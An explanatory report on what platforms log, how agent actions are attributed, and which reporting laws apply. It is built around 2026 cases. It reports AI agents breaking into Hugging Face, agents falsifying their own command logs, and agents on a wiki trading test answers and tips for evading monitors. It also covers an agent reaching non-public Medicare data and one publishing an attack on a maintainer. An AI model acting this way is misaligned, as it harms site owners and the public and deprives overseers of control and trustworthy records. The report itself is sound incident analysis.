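# Logging and reporting duties of platforms that AI agents act upon

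## What a platform sees when an AI agent acts on it

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions through software, such as editing pages, running code or calling APIs (the interfaces programs use to send requests to each other), with little step-by-step human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as working in a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software (the harness) turns the model's output into an action and returns the outcome to the model, and the model plans again.

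Many of those actions take place on a platform, meaning a code host, cloud provider, API or website that the agent's operator does not control. The platform's staff did not deploy the agent and may not know it exists. If it deletes someone's files or breaks into someone's server, the platform's records are often the first evidence anyone has. This raises the policy questions of what platforms should have to record, how investigators should trace an action to whoever is responsible for it, and who should be told when something goes wrong.

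### The parties and the three duties

Five parties are involved when an AI agent acts on a platform. The developer trains the underlying model. The model vendor hosts the model, answers the agent's calls to it and logs those calls against a customer account. OpenAI and Anthropic are both developers and vendors, while companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI serve models that other organisations trained. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent, such as a bank running thousands of agents or a programmer using a coding assistant on a laptop. The platform is the service the agent acts on. The affected person may be a customer of the platform, a stranger to it, or the platform company itself.

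The roles overlap in practice. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that a company may run an agent and offer it to separate users, who give it instructions. The operator and the person who made the request are then different parties. An operator can also run a model on its own hardware, in which case there is no vendor.

The duties discussed here are recording, attribution and reporting. Recording means keeping an activity log, a time-stamped list of actions and the accounts or credentials used to take them. Attribution means linking an observed action to the agent, the account and the legal person responsible for it. Reporting covers abuse reports, which are notices that somebody is misusing a service, and incident reports, which are notices to a regulator or affected parties of a harmful event or security breach.

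A platform can perform any one of these duties without the others. It can keep thorough logs that nobody reads, or report a break-in within an hour without knowing whose agent was responsible. The duties also burden different people. Logging affects every user, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong, while reporting applies only after an event. Attribution is needed after an event but may depend on identity information that the platform had to collect beforehand.

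### One push and one server

Suppose that Dana, a programmer at a small online shop, asks a coding agent on her laptop to fix a bug in the checkout page and test the fix on a server. The agent calls a model that a vendor hosts. Dana has given it two of her own credentials. One is a personal access token for GitHub, where the shop keeps its code in a project store known as a repository. The other is an access key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), from which the shop rents its servers. The agent writes the fix, pushes (uploads) it to the repository and starts a server. The two platforms now hold entries roughly like these:

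| | GitHub | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 December 2026, 14:03:12 UTC | 1 December 2026, 14:05:40 UTC |
| Action | git.push to example-shop/checkout | StartInstances in region us-east-1 |
| Account | dana-r | user Dana in account 123456789012 |
| Credential | personal access token: its hash, ID and permissions | access key: its ID |
| IP address | 203.0.113.24 (hidden from the shop by default) | 203.0.113.24 |
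| Client software | git | aws-cli |

These are real fields with fictional values. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists the fields that accompany a push, and AWS's *CloudTrail log file examples* contains a sample entry from CloudTrail, the AWS logging service, for starting a server. According to GitHub's *Displaying IP addresses in the audit log for your organization*, the shop's owners would see the IP address in GitHub's log only if they had turned on the setting that displays it.

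These records are good for ordinary security work. If a thief had copied Dana's token, an enterprise customer could search its audit log for the token's hash, a fingerprint that GitHub computes from the token, and retrieve every logged event that used the token. GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise* describes this procedure.

These records do not last long. GitHub's *Reviewing the audit log for your organization* says that audit log entries are generally kept for 180 days, but Git events, which include pushes, are kept for only seven. AWS customers can search the last 90 days of event history, according to AWS's *How do I use CloudTrail to track API calls*. If the checkout page started leaking card numbers three weeks after the push, the shop would still find the changed code in its repository, but the entry showing which token put it there would be gone unless the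 shop had been copying its log to its own storage. An affected customer of the shop could not check the log in any case, because only an organisation's owners can open it.

### What the entries leave out

Neither entry shows whether a person or a program acted. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes the token as a replacement for a password, intended for access "on behalf of yourself", so GitHub's log lists Dana as the actor. The line for client software does not distinguish Dana from her agent, because both use the same git program and the same AWS command-line tool.

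The entries also contain nothing about the model. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* lists the identity details that AWS can record about a request: the type of identity, the account, the user or role, the access key, any temporary session, and the original user behind a borrowed role. The list has no field for a model or an instruction.

The missing instruction is the most serious gap for anyone trying to assign responsibility. Dana may have told the agent to start that server. The agent may have started it unprompted to test its fix. It may have followed text planted in a web page it read, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the agent may have been idle while somebody else used a stolen key through Dana's network. All four could produce the same line in CloudTrail, even though different people would be responsible.

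A platform can record more when an agent reaches it through a route the platform built. AWS runs servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to outside tools, and those servers add a marker to every request they pass along. If Dana's agent had used one of these servers, and the account holder had switched on an extra class of logging, the log entry would have contained the label "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com", which a caller cannot forge because AWS adds it. But AWS acknowledges in its security guidance that when an agent runs an ordinary command-line instruction, the request goes straight to the service with the developer's existing credentials and carries no marker. Coding agents typically have a command line, so most of them can send unmarked requests.

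GitHub records more about its own agent, Copilot. *Audit log events for agents* lists a field that marks the actor as an AI agent, an identifier for the agent's session, and the name of the person who started the task. Since March 2026, each commit (saved change) by the Copilot coding agent has also included a link to the full session log, according to *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*. *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (July 2026) introduced a feature that lets enterprise customers collect the prompts, responses and tool calls.

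GitHub can record the three missing facts for Copilot because it supplies both the agent and the platform. Dana's agent came from somewhere else and presented a token that identified Dana, so GitHub had nothing further to record. In a middle case, an outside app is itself registered with GitHub and acts for a user with that user's permission. GitHub still lists the user as the actor but also records the type of token, which at least shows that an app was involved.

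### Who holds the rest of the evidence

The facts missing from the platforms' logs exist elsewhere. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty to evidence being split among parties who cannot see each other's records. They stress that agents are not inherently more anonymous than people, since agents use the same accounts, networks and APIs and leave much the same traces.

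In Dana's case, the platforms can together see a push, a server start, the credentials and the network address. GitHub sees the push and AWS sees the server start, but neither sees both. Chan and colleagues note that, in general, a service provider knows only about the outputs relevant to its service.

Chocron and colleagues assume that the model vendor keeps, for a limited time, the input and output of every model call, along with the time, session and customer account. The vendor's log for 14:03 would therefore contain Dana's request, parts of the shop's code, and the model's proposal to run a push command. It would not show whether the command ran, or whether it ran as proposed, because everything after the model's reply happens on Dana's laptop.

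Dana, the operator, has what connects the two halves: the standing instructions she gave the agent, the list of tools it could use, the credentials, and any history the harness saved. She can read that history to see what happened. Attribution is therefore nearly trivial when the operator is known and cooperative. It is harder when the operator is unknown, has kept no records, or is the wrongdoer.

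Without the operator's help, investigators have to match the platform's log to a vendor's, and the platform's entry does not identify the vendor. Even a willing vendor would have to find one session among the many running at that moment, with little more than a timestamp to go on. When an OpenAI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2026, the link between the two companies emerged only after their separate investigations converged. Investigators can do this matching by hand, and Chocron and colleagues concede that existing methods suffice for individual incidents. But they worry about volume, because each case needs its own inquiry across several organisations while agents generate incidents at machine speed. If the operator runs the model on its own machines, there is no vendor log to match.

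How much this matters depends on who controls the agents and the systems they act on. Reid and colleagues distinguish settings where one organisation governs every agent, settings where several organisations share agreed rules, and the open internet, where no central authority governs. A company whose agents act on its own systems can match up all the logs itself. Once an agent acts on someone else's platform, the organisation that deployed it no longer has access to the controls or the records there.

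### Shared tokens and short-lived sub-agents

Even a complete log can accurately record which token was used without showing who used it. If Dana pushes some code herself on the same afternoon, with the same token as the agent, the log doesn't separate her pushes from the agent's, and a search on the token's hash returns both. The same is true if a colleague or a second agent uses the token.

Sharing of this kind is common. AWS says that developers, left to themselves, often let agents use personal administrator credentials, roles shared by a whole development team, or the roles that run live systems. For web applications in which several people set tasks for an agent through one shared role, AWS describes a partial remedy, which is to attach each person's identifier to the session so that every request they make there can be traced to them. This works only if an administrator has already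 granted the right permission. The log still records the agent's own calls to other AWS services under the agent's role.

Sub-agents add another ambiguity. An agent may hand part of its task to a copy of itself or to a more specialised agent, and Chan and colleagues observe that there are no methods for determining when this has happened. Suppose Dana's agent creates five sub-agents, and one of them obtains temporary AWS credentials that expire after an hour, starts the server and finishes. The log entry for the server start contains a temporary key and a session name chosen by the software that requested the credentials. To trace the server start to Dana, an investigator has to find the earlier entry in which the sub-agent obtained the credentials, and repeat the search if one temporary role was used to enter another. By then the sub-agent no longer exists, so it can't be inspected or switched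 off. If all five had used Dana's permanent key, the log would not show that there was more than one of them.

### Six views on what to change

Some people would rely on existing law because they think current duties to report breaches and abuse already cover harm done through agents. Advocates of agent identification want each request to carry an identifier that leads to the agent's operator, possibly backed by a cryptographic signature or a delegated credential that distinguishes the agent from the user. Know-your-customer rules would require platforms to verify the person or company behind an account, whatever software that customer runs. Others would leave ordinary activity unidentified and trace the responsible account only after someone is harmed, for instance by planting a distinctive phrase for the agent to read and asking vendors to search their logs for it. Another proposal is to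 place the duty on developers and operators, because they hold prompts and model logs that platforms lack. Opponents of any general duty argue that the safety gained by logging and identifying everyone would not justify the loss of privacy and anonymity and the expense to small platforms.

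## Cases from 2026: who recorded what, and who was told

These views can be tested against four cases from 2026. In three, OpenAI was running its own agents in training or tests, so it was developer, vendor and operator at once. Attribution should have been easiest in these cases, since one company held most of the evidence on the agents' side. In the fourth, an anonymous person ran an agent on GitHub.

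### Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. Wijk and Cotra of the evaluation group METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' transcripts. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they estimated that roughly 1,200 agents had messaged each other without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

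Hugging Face ended up with an unusually full record. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, mentions a log of more than 17,000 attacker events. The company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and explains where they came from. The agents had been working from a machine on another provider's infrastructure. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of the agents' own logs from that machine, then matched them against the platform's. The count therefore depends on evidence from a computer that Hugging Face did not run, so a rule about what platforms must log would not have produced it.

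The logs were also hard to use. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's report, several security tools raised alerts during the attack, but nothing combined them into one urgent warning. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded their traffic. Commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face read the events because the material looked like an attack, so the staff ran an open-weight model on their own servers.

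Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself, through monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. OpenAI says the compromise of Hugging Face's systems began on 11 July. The last recorded action came on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access, so detection took about two days.

By 16 July the company had disclosed the incident publicly and reported it to law enforcement. It attributed the incident to an autonomous agent system, but did not know whose system it was, which model the agents used, or whether a vendor hosted that model. The public disclosure was still useful because it warned users to replace their access tokens and check recent activity on their accounts.

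OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what followed. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which staff did not yet connect with Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company, and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the attacker had stolen them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was the source. Hugging Face then reported that its own investigation had found an OpenAI hostname and the same storage account. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

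The match came from two credentials, a hostname and a storage account, and from two security teams comparing what they had found. Account records alone would have led to the wrong people, because the agents had collected 14 Hugging Face users' credentials from a public dataset, and anything done with them would appear under the names of users who had nothing to do with it. It is unclear when Hugging Face first saw the OpenAI hostname. If its staff had it before 16 July and had recognised it, they might have identified the source several days sooner.

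OpenAI also had earlier chances to respond. On 13 May one of its agents used an exposed Hugging Face token to search for a file, and on 26 May others used six such tokens and set up a repository and a small app on the site. Around the same time, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. Responders traced a security alert on 27 June to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI says it has no evidence linking the 26 May activity to the July attack, but accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response.

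OpenAI's internal records were much richer than anything a platform could keep. They contained the agents' commands and written reasoning, which allowed Wijk and colleagues to study motives. But in roughly 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, an agent had at some point made the record show a different command from the one it ran, so anyone relying on developers' logs has to allow for agents that can alter them. The investigators describe all the faking they saw as small in scale. They also say that a small part of the activity was missing from their data, and that there was so much data that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

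Another set of records was public for over two months. The agents had stored pieces of code in a link-shortening service, with each short link holding a fragment and the address of the next. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, by a group of outside researchers, reconstructs more than 80,000 pieces of attack code from these links. Three of the researchers run a startup called Parse, and they began investigating after learning on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. They told Hugging Face about the links on 21 September and OpenAI on 24 September.

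Hugging Face replied that it knew the agents had used link shorteners but had not known of this list. It said the contents duplicated material it already had and that it had revoked the exposed keys in July, so the late discovery seems to have done little further damage. The case shows that even a victim with outside forensic specialists can miss a large public trail on somebody else's service. The researchers have not named that service, and it is unclear whether its owner knew what it was storing.

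### DseWiki

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, was largely dormant by 2026, but anyone could still edit it. OpenAI's agents used it as a message board for roughly two months, according to Fortune (2026), which relied on a report by independent researchers known as the Nightingale collective. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that the agents were trading answers to a timed test, along with tips on cheating and avoiding human monitors.

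The edits themselves served as the record, and the researchers attributed more than 15,000 of them to AI agents. According to a timeline by Willison, the agents began posting lists of links on 24 May. A human moderator noticed on 2 June and cleaned up what looked like spam. Activity surged on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week. On 19 June the agents worked out that somebody was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies whose names started with ZZZ.

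The moderator noticed the problem within about nine days but misread it, which was reasonable because junk links are common on old wikis. Few people would think to report them to an authority or ask which AI company was responsible. Moderators normally delete such links, which also removes evidence unless the wiki software keeps the deleted pages.

The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a burst on 1 and 2 July. Willison presumes, from the timing alone, that OpenAI had shut the agents down. If he is right, and if the wiki was the reason, somebody at OpenAI knew of the edits about ten weeks before anyone outside the company published the connection.

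That publication came in early September. The researchers had found the edits in late August while searching the web for signs of unauthorised agents, and they took their report to Reuters. An OpenAI spokesperson told the agency that the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face, so it would not have belonged in a report on that incident, and that the company had disclosed relevant incidents. Among the critics, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering the European Union, and whether this proved that disclosure should be mandatory. The dispute was about what officials had been told, and it is unclear whether OpenAI ever told the person who runs the wiki.

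More sites turned up within days. Reuters reported at least ten, while researchers cited in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) counted at least 12. Many were tiny, including a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and a 20-year-old hobby site about text editors. None of their owners answered Reuters's messages. The University of Toronto said it was looking into the matter.

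Any general duty on platforms would cover these sites too. A teacher's wiki has no security team and may have nobody who reads its logs. Requiring its owner to identify agents and report incidents would probably have changed nothing here. If OpenAI had messaged the owner, the owner would at least have known what to look for.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics site for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent retrieved public and non-public data from the site between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still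 18 June in the United States.

The contents of the portal's own logs are not public. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, does not appear in Information Age's timeline between the access in June and an email from OpenAI in September. If its logs captured the agent's requests, nobody seems to have acted on them.

OpenAI found the access in its own records when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. OpenAI did not need to match records with another company, because it was reading its own agents' transcripts. Finding the right run among so many was the slow part.

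OpenAI then waited about four more weeks. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. OpenAI explained that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a private account or password. It reported no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials, and offered a briefing.

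The message then moved slowly through the government:

- Services Australia's security team found the email on 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of the inbox.
- On 15 September the team confirmed that the vulnerability was real. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, on the same day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian.
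- The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard nine days after OpenAI's email.
- Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke publicly about the incident on 23 September. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, reported that three other government systems might also have been affected. Richard Marles, acting prime minister for part of September, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and said Altman had not mentioned the incident.

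Most of the anger was about the delay, and OpenAI has said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. It is much less clear that the delay broke any law. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) says an inquiry would examine possible criminal charges, but those would presumably concern the access itself. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that laws planned for 2027 may require AI companies to report breaches by their products. The government would have little need for that provision if existing law clearly required OpenAI to report. Schneier raised a similar question about access in the Hugging Face case, asking why the United States was not charging OpenAI under its main anti-hacking statute.

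Whether the incident was a "breach" is disputed. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined archived copies of the site and found that its code directed visitors to an address that required no login. The agent may therefore have gone where the site sent it. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, which describes a way of making the server execute instructions. The agent's activity log could probably settle the question, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released it when Martin wrote in late September.

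OpenAI's first notice may also have been wrong about credentials. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* contradicts the email's statement that there was no evidence of access to them. The possible error is a reason for the recipient to ask for the underlying logs sooner than twelve days after the email arrives. It doesn't justify delaying early notices, since they often need correcting.

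### An agent on GitHub with an anonymous operator

In February 2026, a GitHub account named MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project had reserved the task for human contributors. The agent behind the account responded with a blog post that attacked Shambaugh by name and accused him of prejudice. Shambaugh described the episode on his own blog in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

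The public record was complete enough, since GitHub displayed the proposal, the comments, the times and the account name. Shambaugh noticed the attack almost immediately because he was its target. The agent's website also described it as an AI agent.

But none of this identified the human behind the account. The account was openly an agent's, whereas an agent using Dana's token would appear in GitHub's log as a human. GitHub presumably had an email address and network addresses for the account, but Shambaugh could not see them, and it is unclear whether GitHub looked into who was behind it.

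Attribution depended on what the operator chose to disclose. Shambaugh publicly asked whoever ran the agent to get in touch, and later that month someone did, anonymously. This person said that the agent ran on a separate virtual machine and switched between models from several vendors, so that no one company could see everything it was doing. Each vendor's logs would therefore have covered only part of the agent's activity. The operator also denied telling the agent to write the post or reviewing it beforehand. GitHub had no record of the instructions, so its data could not confirm or refute this.

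The incident harmed one man's reputation, but nobody broke into a server, so breach-reporting rules would not obviously apply. The natural channel was an abuse report to GitHub. Without further inquiry, such a report could at most have led GitHub to close the account.

### How long each step took

The delays below are counted from the first known action on each platform or, for the link shortener, from the days of the attack.

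| Case | First known action | Somebody noticed | Source identified | Affected platform told the source | Authorities told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 13 July, by Hugging Face (2 days) | 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (9 days) | By 16 July, source unknown (5 days) |
| Link-shortener records of the same attack | 8 to 13 July | After 11 September, by outside researchers (about 2 months) | September, by the same researchers | Hugging Face told of the links on 21 September (about 10 weeks); link shortener unknown | Unknown |
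| DseWiki | 24 May or earlier | 2 June, as spam (9 days or more) | By OpenAI: unknown, perhaps by 22 June. By outsiders: late August (about 3 months) | Unknown | Dates unknown |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August, by OpenAI (at most 55 days) | At the same time | 10 September (84 days) | Signals Directorate, 15 September (89 days) |
| matplotlib | February | Almost at once, by the target | Anonymous contact later that month; name unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

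Legal reporting deadlines usually start when an organisation discovers an incident. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 55 days to discover the incident and at least 29 more to send its email, so even a strict deadline could have shortened only the second period. To shorten the first, OpenAI would have had to monitor its agents more closely while they ran, or Services Australia would have had to notice the requests itself.

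These figures may not be typical, because the table can include delays only for incidents that somebody found. There is no count of the agents that acted on outside platforms without causing trouble, so the cases cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm. They also do not show that OpenAI's agents misbehave more than those of other developers, which may have had fewer incidents or may have found or disclosed fewer.

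The cases are not independent of each other. OpenAI came across the Medicare access in a review that followed the Hugging Face attack. The founders of Parse found the link-shortener records after learning that the agents described in the wiki report had also tried to use their product. One discovery led to another partly because all the cases involved the same company, which had kept its transcripts and, once it looked, was willing to acknowledge the agents as its own. None of the four cases involved a criminal running an open-weight model on rented servers, who would give investigators neither transcripts nor an acknowledgment.

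## The view that existing reporting laws are enough

Breach laws base the duty to report on the harm, so the duty applies even if the attacker is unknown. If a criminal ran an open-weight model on rented servers and used it as an agent to break into a cloud provider, investigators might never identify the criminal, but the provider would still have to tell regulators, and often its customers, about the break-in. A customer whose password has leaked should change it whether a person or an AI agent took it, and the provider can warn the customer without knowing which it was.

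This is the strongest argument for relying on existing law, but there is also a practical one. Staff responding to a break-in can often tell that someone has copied a database, but because platform logs rarely separate agents from people, they could not tell whether a rule written only for agents applied. Automated attacks also predate language models, and legislators managed without a separate reporting regime for each of worms, botnets and spam scripts.

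Few organisations defend this position explicitly, and it is easier to see in what industry asks of governments. In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators told the US Congress that AI threats made it urgent to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for another ten years, according to Geller (2026), in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*. Congress wrote that law to protect companies that share signs of an attack with each other and with the government. The associations wanted to keep an existing law in response to a new threat, though their request was not about agents on other people's platforms. Companies commenting on a pending US reporting rule have mostly asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and closer alignment with other federal rules, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting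 Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

### What the laws require

Five laws matter most here. The two US laws are the statute on reporting child sexual abuse material and the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), whose reporting duties had not taken effect by November 2026. The three European laws are the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online intermediaries; the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR); and NIS2, a directive on the cybersecurity of important sectors.

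| Law | Trigger | Who must act | Who hears | Deadline | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 2258A | Actual knowledge of apparent child sexual abuse material or certain related crimes | Online service providers | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) | As soon as reasonably possible | Contents of the report, for one year |
| DSA Article 16 | A notice from anyone about allegedly illegal content | Hosting services | The person who sent the notice | A "timely" decision | No activity log |
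| DSA Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Hosting services | Police or judicial authorities | Promptly | No activity log |
| GDPR Article 33 | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The organisation that decides how the data is used (the controller) | Data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | An internal record of every breach |
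| GDPR Article 34 | A breach likely to put people at high risk | The controller | The people concerned | Without undue delay | As above |
| NIS2 Article 23 | A significant incident | Companies in listed sectors, including cloud providers | National response team or regulator, and sometimes customers | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report a month later | Activity logs, for a period the company sets |
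| CIRCIA | A qualifying cyber incident or a ransom payment | Covered critical infrastructure companies | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 72 hours for incidents, 24 for ransoms | At least two years, under the 2024 proposal |

None of these laws exempts harm done by software, which supports the view, but they all depend on somebody at the platform finding out about the harm.

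Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a provider's duty to report child abuse begins when it has "actual knowledge" of the facts. A provider that knowingly fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it is smaller, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*. The provider does not have to search its users' content. If an agent uploaded child-abuse images and a moderator saw them, the provider would have to report the account as it would for a human uploader, but it would have no duty to report if nobody looked.

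Congress also used this statute to preserve evidence. The *Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) requires providers to keep the contents of a report for a year, up from 90 days. This rule is narrow, because it covers only material that somebody has already reported, but it would be hard to copy for agents. A moderator can usually recognise child abuse imagery as illegal from the file itself, whereas a code upload or a server start looks the same whether or not the user asked for it.

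Under the DSA, anyone can notify a hosting service of a specific item they consider illegal. The notice must explain why and give the item's exact location. The host must then decide what to do and tell the sender. If Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer whom an agent attacked in a blog post, had been in the EU and thought the post defamatory, he could have sent such a notice to the blog's host. The host would have had to decide what to do about the post, but not to find out who ran the agent. Article 18 also requires hosts to contact the authorities even if nobody has sent a notice, but only about suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, which would not normally include stealing passwords.

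The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, among other outcomes. The cause can be accidental or unlawful, so a breach caused by an agent's mistake also counts. Responsibility depends on whose data it is. GitHub is the controller for the account details of Dana, the programmer whose agent pushed code for an online shop. If the shop had stored its customers' addresses in its repository, the shop would be the controller for those addresses and GitHub would only process them on its behalf. After a break-in, GitHub would have to tell the shop without undue delay, and the shop would have 72 hours to notify the authority. Under European regulators' guidance, the 72 hours start when GitHub informs the shop.

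### NIS2 and its logging rules

NIS2 comes closest to a full set of duties for platforms because it covers both reporting and logging. It generally applies to organisations with at least 50 staff or more than about €10 million in turnover, in sectors that include cloud computing, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. A large code host would probably count as a cloud provider.

Springlex's *Article 23 Reporting obligations* (2022), a copy of the legal text, sets out the stages of reporting. The early warning mainly has to indicate whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. The 72-hour notification adds the severity and any indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses that other defenders can search for. The final report gives the likely root cause. Filing a report does not in itself increase the company's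 liability. The official text on EUR-Lex (2022) requires member states to set fines for failing to file one. For the most important entities, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) defines a "significant" incident for cloud providers and several other kinds of digital company. A cloud provider must report any compromise of its service's data that results from a "suspectedly malicious action", however few customers it affects. Without suspected malice, a compromise of data counts as significant under the cloud rules only if it affects more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. An incident can also be significant on other grounds, such as a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever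 is lower.

This complicates the claim that the cause of the harm makes no difference. Suppose an agent with a valid token misunderstands its task and overwrites the files of 40 customers. If the provider suspects an attack, it must report the incident. If the agent's operator calls within the hour to explain the mistake, the same damage may fall below the reporting threshold. Agents can do a lot of harm without anyone acting maliciously, so this distinction may matter more for them than it did for older automated attacks.

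The regulation also defines when the reporting deadline starts to run. A company becomes "aware" once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that a significant incident has occurred. It must make that assessment in good time if it sees something suspicious or if an outsider, such as a customer or a journalist, alerts it. If nobody notices an intrusion, the deadline never starts to run.

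The regulation is more specific about logs than anything else in the table. Where appropriate, a provider must record network traffic, logins, changes to user accounts and permissions, the use of administrator accounts, access to critical configuration files, and any switching of logging on or off. It must protect the logs from tampering and, where feasible, keep clocks synchronised so that staff can match entries across systems.

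Even so, full compliance would leave most of the gaps in Dana's log entries. The regulation requires providers to link each user's identity to a single person and to allow shared identities only where necessary. Dana's token is linked only to Dana, and the agent using it does not appear in the log. The required log contents do not include the name of a model or the instruction behind an action. Providers also choose how long to keep logs, so the regulation does not rule out GitHub's practice of showing customers their Git events for only seven days.

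### Deadlines that may change

CIRCIA became law in 2022, but companies don't have to report until CISA finishes the detailed rule. CISA published a proposal in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule. It held town halls on the proposal in June 2026 (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*) and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. Mascellino found it still pending on 10 November. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA.

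The proposal took a purely harm-based approach to its most serious incidents, defining them by their effects, "regardless of cause". It is unclear how much of this has survived. In *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026), the law firm Wiley noted that the final text was not public and listed the scope, deadlines and record-keeping duties among the points companies might still want to contest. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

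In November 2025 the European Commission proposed looser reporting rules in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It would extend the GDPR deadline for reporting a breach from 72 to 96 hours and require a report to the authority only when the breach is likely to put people at high risk, according to CMS's *The EU's digital omnibus*. NIS2 reports would go through a single EU entry point shared with several other regimes. The EU's data protection authorities supported the higher threshold and the longer deadline in February 2026, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

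The member states agreed on their negotiating position in October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), they would replace the single EU entry point with one in each country, and talks with the European Parliament were to begin once Parliament had its own position. The 72-hour rule remains in force until the two sides agree.

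An extra day would make little difference in the 2026 cases, where the long delays came before anyone had to report. The higher threshold could matter more, because authorities would no longer receive reports of minor breaches, and a series of those may be the first sign of a misbehaving agent.

### What a platform may disclose voluntarily

A platform that has no duty to report may still want to tell someone. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what companies that carry or store communications for the public can hand over without a legal demand. The Act distinguishes the contents of communications, such as private messages and files, from customer records, such as names, IP addresses and login times.

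The limits depend on who receives the information:

- A provider may give customer records to any person or company outside government. It may give them to a government body only in certain cases: with the customer's consent, for example, or to protect its own rights or property, or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.
- It may disclose contents with the consent of the sender or a recipient, or where necessary to protect its own rights or property. It may also give them to a government body in an emergency of the same kind, and to the police if it came across them inadvertently and they appear to concern a crime.
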